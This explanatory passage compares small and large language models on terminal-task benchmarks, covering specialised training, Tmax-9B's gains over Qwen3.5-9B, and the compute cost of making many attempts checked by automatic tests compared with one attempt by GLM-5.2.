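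A small model can also do better by specialising, which may suit a company with one repetitive job. In the 2023 narrow imitation experiment, a 7B model trained on one type of factual question answered such questions better than a 13B model trained on general conversations, perhaps partly because it had learned the expected form of the answers.

Training for a broader kind of work brings a smaller advantage. Extra training on terminal tasks raised Tmax-9B's success rate per attempt by 13 points on TBLite and 10 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it still trailed GLM-5.2, which has more than eighty times as many parameters, on both. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve in some attempts. Given 32 attempts at each TBLite task, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of them without the extra training, and Tmax-9B solved 84%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B did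 solve more, 61.8% against 56.2%.

If a user has an automatic test for the result, a small model can overtake GLM-5.2 by trying repeatedly until it passes. Tmax-9B reaches 84% on TBLite with 32 attempts, compared with 72.8% for GLM-5.2 with one. If both models write equally long attempts, 32 attempts by the 9B model take about seven times as much computation as one by GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters. The computation is about equal at four or five attempts. But the small model can run on a user's own machine, where extra attempts may take only time and electricity. Software often comes with suitable tests. For legal advice or a letter to a customer, someone has to judge which attempt is best, and a small model is a poor choice of judge.
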